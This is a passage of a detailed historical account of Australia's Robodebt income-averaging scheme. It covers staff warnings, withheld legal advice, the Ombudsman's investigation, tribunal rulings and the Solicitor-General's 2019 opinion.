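Officials later drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell. An email on 25 November 2015 recorded that Withnell had said the brief was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Royal Commission considered two explanations. Campbell might have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or officials might have kept them from her because they were afraid to deliver bad news, a fear Britton described in evidence. The Commission did not choose between them, but thought neither reflected well on Campbell's management.

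The government extended the scheme to two more tax years in its mid-year budget update at the end of 2015. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the Royal Commission inferred that officials had assumed there were large debts to recover because DHS had found hundreds of thousands of mismatches in earlier years. The 2014 comparison should have made officials cautious about inferring a debt of a particular size from a mismatch.

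### What DHS counted after the expansion

Once the online system was running, DHS publicised the share of letters that led to a debt, which was about 80 per cent for letters sent between July and December 2016. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman rejected that label in 2017, pointing out that a similar share of the old manual investigations had ended without a debt.

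This argument covered only the people who turned out not to have a debt, and left open whether the debts in the other 80 per cent were correct. Most people subject to the OCI had debts based on averaging, so most of the apparent successes probably depended on that disputed method. A false debt raised against someone who never replied counted as a success. To measure accuracy, DHS would have had to recalculate a sample of finished debts from actual earnings.

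Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, told the Royal Commission that she had learned by about September 2016 that DHS was averaging the income of more recipients than it had intended (The New Daily, *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul*, 2022). DHS expanded the online system that month. The Royal Commission found that the focus on savings and numbers meant that stopping "was never an option".

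On 9 March 2016, DSS had another chance to learn that the scheme used averaging. Britton gave a presentation at a DSS forum on payments, and the slides disclosed it. The Royal Commission was satisfied that Wilson, McBride and McGuirk were present, and rejected their evidence that they had been unaware of the averaging until January 2017.

### Colleen Taylor's two warnings

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, had worked for the department for many years and knew the earlier process, in which officers investigated a discrepancy before deciding whether there was a debt. Under the manual version of the scheme in 2015, she became concerned that officers could no longer gather all the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt properly.

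She put her concerns in writing to her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk in early 2016. As Macdonald reports, she wrote that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She added that staff were being asked to collude in raising such debts, and called this fraudulent. Her complaint described debts that should not have existed at all, which the 95 per cent figure alone did not show. She could not say how common they were across the country, but DHS could have found out by checking more files.

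Taylor then took the matter to her assistant director and director. The Attorney-General's Department summary does not record how any of them replied. The help desk was a poor place for this warning because staff normally ask it how to follow a procedure, and Taylor was objecting to the procedure itself. The help desk could treat her message as a request for guidance and close it by repeating the instructions. DHS did not change the method, and the online system went live that July.

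Her second warning came a year later. On 25 January 2017, amid heavy press criticism, Campbell emailed all staff to say that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. The Royal Commission found this statement false. It was close to the assurance Ryman had written into the 2015 cabinet proposal.

Taylor replied directly to Campbell that there had been a "very dramatic change" within the last 18 months, a period going back to the first weeks of the manual programme. According to The Canberra Times, she told Campbell "you are being misled", and explained that she had only ever raised concerns inside the department and wanted to be certain her message arrived.

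Sources disagree about when Taylor spoke up, partly because some describe her first warning and others her second. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour*, a ministerial statement, dates her complaints to superiors to 2016. The Attorney-General's Department summary dates her email to Campbell to 25 January 2017, while Macdonald and The Canberra Times put it in February. The list of exhibits from her hearing, in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 19* (2022), includes emails "from Jan 2016 re concerns" and a later one headed "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary 25 Jan 2017". It therefore appears that Campbell sent her message on 25 January 2017 and Taylor replied in February.

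The list also includes a forwarded copy of the 2017 email, followed by two other documents and then the 2016 emails. Their document numbers all fall within a short range, which suggests that someone forwarded them together. If so, whoever received them could see that Taylor had been making the same complaint for a year.

The Canberra Times reports that after the second warning, Taylor met senior officials, who assured her that they were considering her suggestions. But she had told the head of the department that its public account was untrue and that staff were calculating debts in a new way. By treating these claims as suggestions, officials could thank her without deciding whether she was right. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change.

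Taylor had assumed the information was not reaching Campbell. But in January 2015, Golightly had sent Campbell a draft that described income smoothing. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns of Taylor or another whistleblower. The Northern Daily Leader reported that the Commission found her uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them.

### Other staff

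Jeannie-Marie Blake, who worked on the pilot, later wrote in The Guardian that she had objected from the start and thought the scheme should go no further. She summed up the response to her and others as "resign, transfer or comply". By her account, managers treated objections to the legality of the work as unwillingness to do it. HR Leader reports that Blake has since brought a court claim alleging that the department mistreated her for speaking up. Her account of the pilot came years later from someone in a dispute with her employer, but it is consistent with what Taylor wrote at the time.

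According to The Canberra Times, another frontline worker, Taren Preston, told the Royal Commission about reporting recipients' distress to senior officers, who would answer "So sad, too bad". Distress was a reason to look at a recipient's file again, even though it did not prove that the debt was wrong. The officers seem to have accepted it as an unavoidable part of debt collection.

An anonymous Centrelink employee described a different attitude in the Blue Mountains Gazette's *They don’t care about average Australians*. She said senior officials thought they could release poorly developed online systems to the public and fix faults as they emerged. Managers with this attitude could treat a complaint about averaging as a technical fault, although no website repair could have determined people's fortnightly income from a yearly total.

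Melissa Donnelly, national secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, made the broadest claim. She told The Canberra Times that every frontline worker she had spoken to about the scheme said its failure was obvious from day one. She said many had raised concerns, and that managers had ignored or silenced them and in some cases threatened them. Donnelly was speaking for the union's members, and her statement does not show how many complained in 2015 or 2016, when DHS could most easily have stopped the scheme. But it fits the evidence of anonymous public servants who, Macdonald notes, told the Royal Commission they felt silenced. Some of them left the public service.

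Temporary workers were in a weaker position to object. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many people through labour-hire firms and on short-term contracts to deal with enquiries. Taylor recognised the change because she had worked under the earlier process. Temporary workers who had learned the job under Robodebt would have had nothing to compare it with, and probably less job security if they complained.

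### The tax office

The Australian Taxation Office was harder for DHS to disregard than the department's own staff, because the scheme could not run without tax data. In December 2016 the tax office wrote to DHS with concerns about how it was using that data. Macdonald mentions the letter but does not describe its contents, so it is unclear whether the tax office objected to averaging itself or to another part of the arrangement.

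The letter did not settle the matter, and in July 2017 Tyson Fawcett, a senior director at the tax office, asked DHS for an assurance about how it would use the data in future bulk compliance work. He wanted a discussion by the following week. If that did not happen, he asked DHS to "cease and desist" from using the data until it gave the assurance. He treated the problem as one of data use between two agencies, which DHS could answer with an assurance about its procedures. Whether the data could prove a debt was a separate question, which DHS had treated as settled since McGuirk's policy advice of May 2015.

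In December 2016, the month of the tax office's first letter, the government announced that it would extend the scheme to three more tax years.

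## 2017: public criticism and the Ombudsman's investigation

Until late 2016, most objections to averaging stayed inside DHS and DSS. Then recipients, journalists and politicians began objecting publicly. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. Instead, ministers and officials attacked their critics in the media and insisted that the system had not changed.

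The Ombudsman's office had noticed a high number of complaints in October 2016. In December, complaints about Centrelink debts and data matching almost tripled. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, publicised the complaints his office was receiving, and the press gave Robodebt its name. Several officials told the NACC that they had never experienced such intense coverage.

Most of the complaints were about confusing letters, a poor website and the difficulty of reaching anyone at DHS, problems the department could improve without changing how it calculated debts. But on 7 January 2017, the journalist Peter Martin criticised the calculation itself in the Sydney Morning Herald. He wrote that dividing a yearly wage by 26 consistently produced false debts, and that issuing debt notices without evidence of a debt would break the law. DSS officers had told DHS much the same two years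 earlier.

Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull forwarded the article to Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services. Tudge replied that DHS did not simply average everyone's income, but that Martin had identified a "key methodological change". He said that since July 2015 the department had made recipients more responsible for explaining a discrepancy, whereas previously a Centrelink officer would have made calls first.

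### Defending the scheme

The criticism peaked while the people best placed to assess it were on leave. Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS, was away until 10 January, and the department's chief counsel and its most senior social security lawyer were away until later that month. Barry Jackson, a specialist in property and procurement, was acting secretary. He told Christian Porter, who was covering for Tudge as well as running his own portfolio, that the scheme was working as it should and used an approach that was about 30 years old.

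Jackson was repeating what DHS staff had told him. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, sent a fuller explanation on 4 January. She wrote that averaging dated from at least 1981 and that DHS used it only when a customer did not supply details. Harfield knew little about averaging, and specialists had drafted the text for her, including either Jason Ryman or Scott Britton, who had developed the scheme. DHS was therefore relying on people who had always believed the method was lawful to answer questions about it.

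Harfield said she also proposed to Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge, that DHS declare a major incident and check whether the scheme's original assumptions still held. Golightly angrily told her that this was not her decision. DHS could have re-examined the scheme by declaring a major incident, but the official who could do so was also responsible for delivering the scheme.

Golightly asked staff that week for data that might reveal a problem, as well as data to prove that the system was working. On 8 January she wrote that the Act required DHS to determine eligibility by the fortnight, and that DHS calculated a debt automatically when someone had not engaged. She asked colleagues whether she had understood correctly. The same day, Mark Withnell said in response to Martin's article that a person who failed to reply was "technically breaking the law", and that this entitled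 DHS to act. He added that someone should check this with the lawyers.

According to the NACC, DHS paused the online system in January to improve it and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April. The Attorney-General's Department describes a narrower suspension from February to August, which stopped DHS from averaging the income of people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. Tudge also required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. In February, DHS renamed the programme Employment Income Confirmation. These changes gave some people more time and made the system easier to use, but DHS could still average the income of anyone who did not respond.

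Cassandra Goldie, who led the Australian Council of Social Service, raised concerns with Tudge about implementation, averaging and the reversed burden of proof. He acted on some of her points about implementation but did nothing about the other two problems. The Royal Commission accepted that he was partly trying to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and believed the cabinet decision bound him.

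In public, DHS answered criticism by repeating standard lines that nobody checked for accuracy. The main one was that the method had not changed. Campbell repeated it to all staff on 25 January, 18 days after Tudge described the July 2015 change to the Prime Minister. In February, Golightly proposed telling a ministerial adviser that the method had "fundamentally remained the same" since the early 1990s and that DHS was just completing more reviews. Like the 2015 cabinet proposal, this account left out the investigation that used to come first.

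The government also singled out recipients who had complained. The Royal Commission found that Tudge abused his power by using information about them in the media, because many were vulnerable and depended on his department for their livelihood. The Goulburn Post reported that he had used the media to discourage criticism and hinder scrutiny of the scheme's flaws. Anyone thinking of complaining publicly now had to consider that the minister might respond by publicising details of their case.

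Some people who had received debts under the scheme died by suicide. DHS investigated one man's death at Tudge's request, but it looked only superficially at whether staff had followed procedure and missed that the man's record should have carried a warning that he was vulnerable. By July 2017, Tudge knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

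### The legal advice that DHS did not finish

Jackson noticed that colleagues defended averaging by saying DHS had always done it, without citing a law. Around 4 January he asked Golightly to find the legal authority for it, and two days later DHS's lawyers received instructions to examine the legislation for each type of payment and identify when DHS could assume that someone had earned income evenly. They also had to say whether the department should instead compel employers to provide detailed figures.

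John Barnett, who had worried in 2014 that the debts would be inaccurate, wrote the first draft. On 10 January, his acting superior, Mark Gladman, told the acting chief counsel, Lisa Carmody, that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and suggested asking the Australian Government Solicitor for advice. The written draft was less critical, referring to "some reasonable arguments", but also recommended considering outside advice. Gladman prepared an email to a government solicitor, and Carmody confirmed that the solicitor was available.

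The next day, another DHS lawyer, Glyn Fiveash, gave a clear answer to staff in a different division who had asked how social security debts arose. He said that when a person's payment depended on fortnightly income, DHS could not calculate a debt by dividing a yearly amount by 26. It had to apply the income to the fortnights in which the person had earned or received it. Barnett did not know about this advice, although the acting chief counsel had suggested involving Fiveash in the work.

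On 13 January Carmody produced a firmer version of the draft. She wrote that the law did not expressly provide for averaging but did not preclude it, and she left out the recommendation to seek outside advice. She noted that she had delivered a paper copy to Susan Kruse, the acting deputy secretary who had passed on Jackson's request. Kruse denied receiving it, and the NACC could not establish that she had. Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, received a copy when she returned on 16 January.

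Accounts differ on why the work stopped. Jackson testified that he told Campbell about his request when she came back. The Royal Commission believed him, and found that Campbell had ordered officials to stop responding to the request because she feared that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. Campbell told the NACC that Jackson had not mentioned the issue. Carmody said the work stopped because attention had moved to answering the Ombudsman's questions.

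DHS had another chance to get an answer when newspapers reported a possible class action. Golightly wrote to Musolino on 21 January that she was not sure the department needed formal external advice yet, and did not want to "scare the horses". Two days later, Musolino recommended a full legal review that would cover, among other questions, whether it was lawful to average income without any other information. DHS did not commission the review, apparently because Golightly decided against it. Musolino testified that she did not yet know whether there was a problem, and that she would not have been brave enough to confront Golightly. The Royal Commission criticised Musolino for not telling executives how weak her division's arguments were.

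### DSS gets a different answer

Officials at DSS were also looking for a legal basis as a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff approached. On 15 January, Emma Kate McGuirk, who had moved to DSS from DHS, sent colleagues the two 2014 opinions against averaging. That afternoon, DHS told DSS by telephone that it used averaging as a last resort. Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary, said this surprised her and asked McGuirk to find out whether the practice was lawful.

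McGuirk called Anne Pulford, a DSS lawyer who had checked and approved the 2014 legal advice before Simon Jordan sent it. Pulford told the Royal Commission that McGuirk had conveyed that the department needed a legal justification for raising debts this way and wanted the lawyers' help to provide one. In 2025 she told the NACC that she only vaguely remembered discussing the need for a legal basis, and could not recall whether they had talked about Robodebt itself. But on the day of the call she had emailed her supervisor that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed".

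The written question followed on 18 January. McGuirk asked whether officials could lawfully use averaging as a last resort to determine a debt when a recipient appeared to have been overpaid and had given no information about when they earned the income. She did not mention DHS's power to demand payroll records from employers, which David Mason had cited in 2014 as an argument against averaging.

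Pulford answered "yes" on 24 January. She stressed that the advice was general and that she had no details of the information's source or the period it covered. She wrote that officials had to be guided by the information they could obtain and by whether it cast enough doubt on the rate of payment to justify taking action. But McGuirk had asked about determining a debt, and doubt about a payment could equally justify asking an employer for records.

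DSS relied on the written answer before receiving it. On 19 January Catherine Halbert, a group manager at DSS, cleared talking points for the department's secretary, Finn Pratt, which said that senior staff were comfortable the process was "lawful and clear". McGuirk later said she had already heard from Pulford what the advice was likely to conclude.

Pulford maintained that her two opinions were consistent. She said the 2014 advice dealt with how to calculate an accurate debt from full information, while the 2017 advice dealt with what officials could do when they lacked it. The Royal Commission found that the opinions conflicted and that the second was wrong. It thought Pulford most likely knew this, and that pressure from McGuirk had influenced her, but it did not find that McGuirk had dictated the answer.

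Calling averaging a last resort did not solve the legal problem, because a yearly total was no better evidence of fortnightly earnings when a recipient failed to reply.

### What the Ombudsman asked DHS for

The Ombudsman's staff were interested in averaging from the start. On 22 December 2016 they asked DHS how it had considered the online system's effect on the accuracy of debts, and asked for the relevant documents. A full answer would have included the 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts. At a demonstration of the system on 6 January, Louise Macleod, the acting senior assistant ombudsman, noted that DHS would send her the provision that allowed averaging.

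The formal investigation began on 10 January, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Six days later Macleod and her colleagues met officials from both departments. Wilson, Halbert and McGuirk had received the 2014 opinions the previous day but did not mention them. Afterwards, Britton told Golightly that the investigators were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how DHS had implemented it.

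On 24 January DHS sent the office legal advice from early 2015 about the scheme. It covered matters such as requiring people to respond online and the process for making decisions, but not whether averaging was lawful. At a meeting on 3 February, the two sides agreed that DHS would provide any legal advice that "the department thinks would be useful", so the organisation under investigation could choose what to disclose. DHS lawyers selected the advice that DHS had already sent. The Royal Commission found that Musolino knew Carmody's draft and the Fiveash advice were within the scope of the investigation, but did nothing to have them produced.

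DHS also tried to influence the investigators' report. When they shared an outline on 30 January, a DHS manager told colleagues that the department had a great opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", because the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and might copy the department's wording. Jonathan Hutson, a deputy secretary, wanted to "take out problem areas", especially those on accuracy and fairness. He objected even to words such as "improve" and "clarify", because they suggested something was wrong. Investigators normally let an agency correct factual errors, and Hutson did argue that the outline relied on incorrect press reports, but his instructions went beyond correcting errors.

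### The first DSS reply

On 19 February Macleod asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging, "either in the past or in the context of the OCI". Robert Hurman, the DSS officer handling the request, planned to send only the January opinion. Pulford then found the 2014 advice and told him it also fell within the request. Hurman disagreed at first, arguing that the Ombudsman wanted to know about averaging as a last resort, which the 2014 advice did not discuss. Pulford's branch manager replied that the reason for a request should not be used to narrow its plain language.

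Hurman accepted this and asked Pulford for a paragraph explaining why the two opinions did not contradict each other. At 11 am on 23 February he circulated a draft reply with both opinions attached. That afternoon, Halbert's assistant sent Wilson a version with only the 2017 opinion. Wilson answered "fine to go", and Macleod received the reply at 4.21 pm. It kept Pulford's sentence describing the 2017 opinion but dropped the one describing the 2014 opinion, so Macleod could not tell from it that the department held contrary advice.

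Wilson testified that either she or Halbert might have decided to leave out the older opinion. The Royal Commission concluded that Wilson made the decision, and that she wanted to conceal the opinion from the Ombudsman. In an email on 28 February, Pulford wrote that she understood someone "at Deputy Secretary level" had made the decision, which supports this conclusion. The argument over scope cannot explain the omission, because Hurman had already conceded the point.

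### The second reply

Macleod discovered the gap from the Executive Minute that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015, which DHS had given her in January. Page 10 still included DSS's advice that the proposal would need new legislation. On 24 February she asked DSS for that advice and all related notes, documents and emails by 1 March.

Halbert had become responsible for the issue only shortly before Christmas, and did not know why DSS had dropped its objection. She had telephoned Paul McBride, who said he couldn't remember. Murray Kimber, relying largely on memory because he had thrown out his notebooks, recalled that DHS had promised in February 2015 not to change how it calculated debts. Halbert then asked the department's lawyers for advice that "bridges/explains" the change of position. Pulford replied that DSS had become more comfortable with averaging, but that the legal position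 had not changed.

The draft that Hurman sent Halbert on the evening of 28 February said it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or DHS had later amended it. Eighteen minutes later, Halbert replied that DHS had "adjusted the process" and that DSS had also come to understand it better. By the next morning, a colleague had removed the uncertainty from the draft and written instead that DHS had taken the concerns into account and made adjustments. She added that DSS was satisfied the system met legislative requirements. The draft described Pulford's opinion as specific to the current system, although Pulford had written that it was general.

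DSS replied on 1 March and attached a document that combined the two legal opinions. The Royal Commission identified three false statements in the explanation. These findings come from a sealed chapter that the NACC later published.

| DSS's statement to the Ombudsman | What had happened |
|---|---|
| DHS changed how it planned to use averaging after DSS raised concerns in 2015 | DHS removed averaging from the description of the proposal but kept it in the process |
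| Because of that change, DSS no longer thought new legislation was necessary | DSS stopped objecting after DHS assured it that the calculation of debts would stay the same |
| The 2014 advice concerned a different proposal | DSS had asked its lawyers about calculating debts from averaged yearly income, as Robodebt later did |

DSS did not send the instructions that its lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that the third statement was false. The Royal Commission considered this a deliberate attempt to hide the falsehood. It found that Wilson and Halbert had knowingly misled the Ombudsman. The NACC later made that finding only against Wilson. The emails suggest that several people drafting the reply did not know what had happened in 2015 and presented a guess as fact. Wilson did know, because she had told Golightly herself that DHS could not change how it calculated income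 without new legislation.

### How the Ombudsman's report became a defence of the scheme

By March, Macleod's office had the minute that mentioned a need for legislation and two opinions from the same department that appeared to conflict. It did not have the emails and instructions behind the 2014 advice, or the doubts of DHS's own lawyers. The New Daily (2023) reported that Macleod told the Royal Commission that her team had been concerned about averaging "basically from the outset", but that the final report did not include those concerns. According to The Canberra Times, she could not persuade Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, to include them.

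The office sent Pratt a draft report on 10 March for comment. He signed a reply, prepared by his staff, which said DSS was satisfied that the scheme complied with legislative requirements. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice, but he did not check the claim before signing. The Ombudsman gave his assurance substantial weight and printed the letter as an appendix to the April report.

The report identified flaws in the scheme, but Glenn left the legality of averaging unresolved. In 2026, the NACC summarised the report as having determined that the scheme was consistent with the law. The Royal Commission criticised Glenn for avoiding clear comment. The Canberra Times reported that the Commission found he had failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" by neither obtaining outside legal advice nor recommending that anyone else do so. The Commission concluded that the investigation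 "did more harm than good".

Macleod testified that the Ombudsman would have publicly called on the government to scrap the scheme if her office had seen the 2014 legal advice (InDaily, *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry*, 2023). Her office did receive the brief opinion on 1 March, but she had not seen other emails from 2014. The missing papers would have made the conflict much harder to explain away. But Glenn had enough material to justify asking an independent lawyer, and his office could have demanded documents with a formal notice instead of requesting them informally. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman.

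DHS and DSS used the report, including Pratt's letter, as evidence that the scheme was lawful. This was circular, since the assurance had come from DSS. Tudge quoted the report to deflect criticism, although he knew it did not resolve the basic objections. His successor, Michael Keenan, took office that December and received the executive summary in a briefing pack. DHS told him that the legal basis was sound and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately. Keenan relied on this, but the Royal Commission found that the report did not say what his brief attributed to it.

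### The PwC report that DHS never received

DHS had also hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help with operational problems. Campbell contacted Terry Weber, a partner at the firm, on 31 January 2017, and PwC worked with the department from February until early June. Even a severe report on those problems would not have settled whether averaging was lawful, but ministers could have learned from it how badly the system was working.

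PwC's staff understood that they had to deliver a report, and they had almost finished one when the engagement ended. *Saturday 4 February 2023* (2023), a blog post that appears to reproduce a news account of the hearings, describes the evidence of a Mr West from PwC. He agreed that the firm's assessment amounted to "a very poor report card" for DHS, and said he could not recall anyone hinting that PwC should not deliver the report. Holmes said it "challenges credulity" that nobody at DHS had known the report existed and that PwC had abandoned it without any record of why.

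The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided PwC should not finish and deliver the report, because its account of the scheme's flaws would damage the department's reputation and her own. It inferred this from the fact that the government had contracted for a report and PwC had nearly finished it. DHS therefore had no finished PwC report to show a minister or the Ombudsman.

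## 2017 to 2019: tribunal rulings, outside lawyers and the end of income averaging

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that income averaging was unlawful. Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal for almost 40 years, held that averaged tax data was not enough evidence to calculate a debt. The Ombudsman's report a month later left the legality of averaging unresolved. Carney ruled the same way in four more cases that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

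Many of his colleagues also rejected averaged debts. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases from 2016 onwards in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because DHS had calculated it by averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. The minister Bill Shorten put the number of defeats at 424 in an answer to parliament, transcribed in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On either count, DHS lost almost four in five of these cases. The 114 decisions in its favour carry less weight, because the members did not consider the legal provisions that might have made averaging unlawful.

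### Why the defeats changed nothing

A first-level tribunal ruling decided what one person owed and set no binding precedent. The hearings were private and the decisions unpublished, so DHS could comply by recalculating one debt and closing the file.

If DHS thought the tribunal was wrong, it could appeal to the second level, where decisions were public. An appeal might have settled the question, but it would also have revealed the ruling DHS was challenging. DHS did not appeal Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed. The Royal Commission found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning" in them, and that the lack of appeals protected DSS from the publicity it would have faced if people had known how many such decisions there were.

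It is harder to say how far DHS intended this. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its appeals branch, testified that she had never read Carney's March ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, so a manager could easily miss one. But this one appeared in a summary of tribunal cases about the online system, which Bundy sent to Annette Musolino, the chief counsel. The 18 May 2017 version said there were no grounds for appeal. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Bundy accepted at the Royal Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct. DHS did not ask what a correct decision about one averaged debt implied for the others.

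At least one official seems to have seen the risk. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) described an email whose writer used the phrase "Pandora's box" when discussing not appealing rulings that had reduced debts to zero. Musolino accepted that she should have set up a system to monitor legal issues in tribunal decisions but hadn't.

In September 2017 Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Leaving the post freed Carney to criticise the scheme in public. He said he would otherwise have had to resign to do so.

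### A lecture that DHS treated as a media risk

The legal argument reached senior DHS officials by another route that July. Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, was due to give the main lecture at an administrative law conference in Canberra, and DHS registered nine officers to attend. Maris Stipnieks, a senior DHS lawyer, agreed to email Musolino and a colleague if anything controversial came up. The colleague replied that she looked forward to "NOT hearing from" him.

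Stipnieks sent five emails during the lecture. He reported that Hanks considered averaging inconsistent with social security law, had criticised the Ombudsman for not examining the point, and had suggested that someone test it in the Federal Court. That evening, Musolino summarised Hanks's comments for Kathryn Campbell, who was still the secretary of DHS. Musolino wrote that "none of the criticisms are new" and that the media team was watching for press coverage. Four days later, Campbell wrote "Noted" on a printed copy of the summary.

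Musolino told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had probably read the published lecture but had not asked anyone to examine its merits, because she relied on her lawyers to tell her anything she needed to know. Stipnieks's branch recorded that it was considering the issues, but he could not recall any result. Musolino was right that the criticisms were familiar, but DHS's lawyers had not answered them in January, when they privately described the arguments for averaging as weak.

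### The new secretary's question

Renee Leon took over from Campbell at DHS in October 2017, and Campbell became secretary of DSS. Leon's introductory brief said that the online system had not changed how DHS assessed income, and that the Ombudsman had found the system could calculate debts accurately. It did not mention any legal doubt.

She learned of one because a recipient complained. In October 2015 DHS had raised debts of $9,342 against the man, who had worked for eight employers. Carney ruled in September 2017 that the averages were insufficient evidence of a debt or its size, because DHS had not used its powers to get fortnightly figures from the employers. DHS recalculated the debts at $551.19 and refunded the $5,730.81 he had overpaid. He then claimed compensation and said he would speak to a television programme. In February 2018, more than five months after the ruling, Musolino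 told Leon about the case in an email headed "potential media interest".

Leon wrote on the email, "Did we make an error?" and asked for a copy of the decision. Musolino replied on 6 March, using advice that Stipnieks's branch had drafted. She said DHS had made no error because it had relied on the information it had at the time. She described averaging as an assumption that pay records could easily displace. She thought this made an averaged debt more vulnerable on review, but that the original decision was still "defensible and reasonable". She added that the Ombudsman had not concluded that averaging was improper or unlawful.

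This did not answer Carney's objection. He had held that the estimate was not enough to establish a debt, rather than simply replacing a reasonable estimate with better evidence. Musolino also did not tell Leon about the 2014 DSS advice or her own division's doubts in 2017.

On 3 April Carney published an article explaining his reasoning, and The Guardian reported it the next day. DHS had drafted a response saying it "strictly adheres to legislation", but Stipnieks changed this to a denial of claims that it had acted inconsistently with the legislation. Leon wrote on a copy of the article that she wanted advice. By her account, she asked Musolino twice at their next monthly meeting whether DHS was confident in the scheme's legal basis. Musolino said it was, because a decision-maker could rely on the best available evidence. She later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had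 believed this.

The Royal Commission objected that even the best available evidence must be capable of supporting the decision. But it thought that Leon, who was new to the department, could reasonably rely on her chief counsel at this stage. Leon had asked the right question and received an answer within days. However, the lawyers who answered belonged to the division that had been defending the method, and DHS did not seek an outside opinion for another year.

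### The Clayton Utz draft

At DSS, Carney's article had more effect. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, had doubted since early 2017 that averaging was lawful. She asked to seek outside advice, but her superiors refused. By May 2018 Allyson Essex, a branch manager, shared her concern. In July, while acting in a more senior post, Essex told staff to obtain advice. Lumley instructed the department's lawyers on 11 July, and on 14 August the law firm Clayton Utz emailed them draft advice that the averaging was not permissible.

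The draft never became final, although DSS paid the firm's invoice. Officials called such an opinion "draft advice" and could treat it as not binding. DSS lawyers left the officials who had requested the advice to decide what to do with it, which seems to have been the usual practice in the public service.

Essex agreed in September that the minister should receive a submission about the draft. She testified that she had also told two officials senior to her, Nathan Williamson and Brenton Philp. Both denied it, and the Royal Commission believed them. Lumley compiled a folder for Essex, possibly in November, containing a chronology and all the legal advice on the scheme. On 11 December she emailed her director to ask what was happening. He forwarded the email to Essex, but by then nobody was working on the submission.

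The Royal Commission suggested that Essex hesitated because she realised the advice would be a serious problem for Campbell, who had run DHS when it built the scheme and by then ran DSS. Campbell said she did not learn of the draft until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

Holmes wrote that the draft should at least have led officials to immediately seek the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister. Instead, on 2 October 2018, seven weeks after the draft arrived, DHS began reviews under another new version of the scheme, Check and Update Past Income.

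### Masterton and the government solicitor

Madeleine Masterton, a welfare recipient, went to court over whether averaging was lawful before officials did. On 4 February 2019, she asked the Federal Court to review the decision to raise a debt against her. Hanks led her legal team. Unlike a first-level tribunal member, the court could rule publicly on whether averaging was lawful.

Five days later DHS recalculated her debt. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported that, according to emails shown to the Royal Commission, the department preferred this to letting the test case proceed. Craig Storen, a former general manager, said DHS still considered averaging valid, which led Holmes to question how confident it could have been. DHS had also corrected debts after tribunal defeats, but this time it did so before anyone could rule on the debt.

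The case led DHS to ask for independent advice. On 7 March Leon agreed to a lawyer's suggestion that the Australian Government Solicitor assess Masterton's prospects. The solicitor's draft advice reached Leon on 27 March. It gave Masterton a "very good" chance of winning and recommended that DHS consult senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the scheme as a whole.

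During those three weeks, DHS also persuaded the Ombudsman not to comment on the scheme's legality. Michael Manthorpe, who now held the office, had sent Leon a draft follow-up to the 2017 report that included a section on the subject. On 8 March, the day after she agreed to seek advice, Leon wrote to him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and raised concerns about how his comments might affect the Masterton case. He removed the section five days later. He sent her the final version on 29 March, two days after she received the solicitor's draft, but she did not correct what she had told him.

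DHS took five months to prepare and deliver its request for the Solicitor-General's opinion, and continued to raise debts based on averaged income during that time. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible for the department, never received the solicitor's advice in writing. Leon had arranged for officials to brief him orally so that fewer people would see the advice. The Royal Commission concluded that they told him about it on 4 July, although he disputed this.

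On 31 July Robert said publicly that 99.2 per cent of the debts DHS had raised were correct. He later explained that only 0.8 per cent had been overturned on appeal. He was therefore counting every debt that had not been appealed as correct. The Royal Commission found that DHS's own officers had revised about 16 per cent of the cases in which it raised a debt, before counting any tribunal decisions.

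### The Solicitor-General's opinion

On 24 September 2019, DHS received the Solicitor-General's opinion that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Musolino gave Leon a copy the same day, but Robert did not learn of it until 29 October, and DSS received it on 7 November.

On 11 October another barrister advised DHS that it had no properly arguable defence to a second court case, brought by Deanna Amato, and should make every effort to settle. By then officials could have little doubt about the legal position. The Royal Commission did not accuse Leon of bad faith over the delay. It thought her hesitation might partly reflect a culture that predated her tenure, in which officials avoided passing on bad news.

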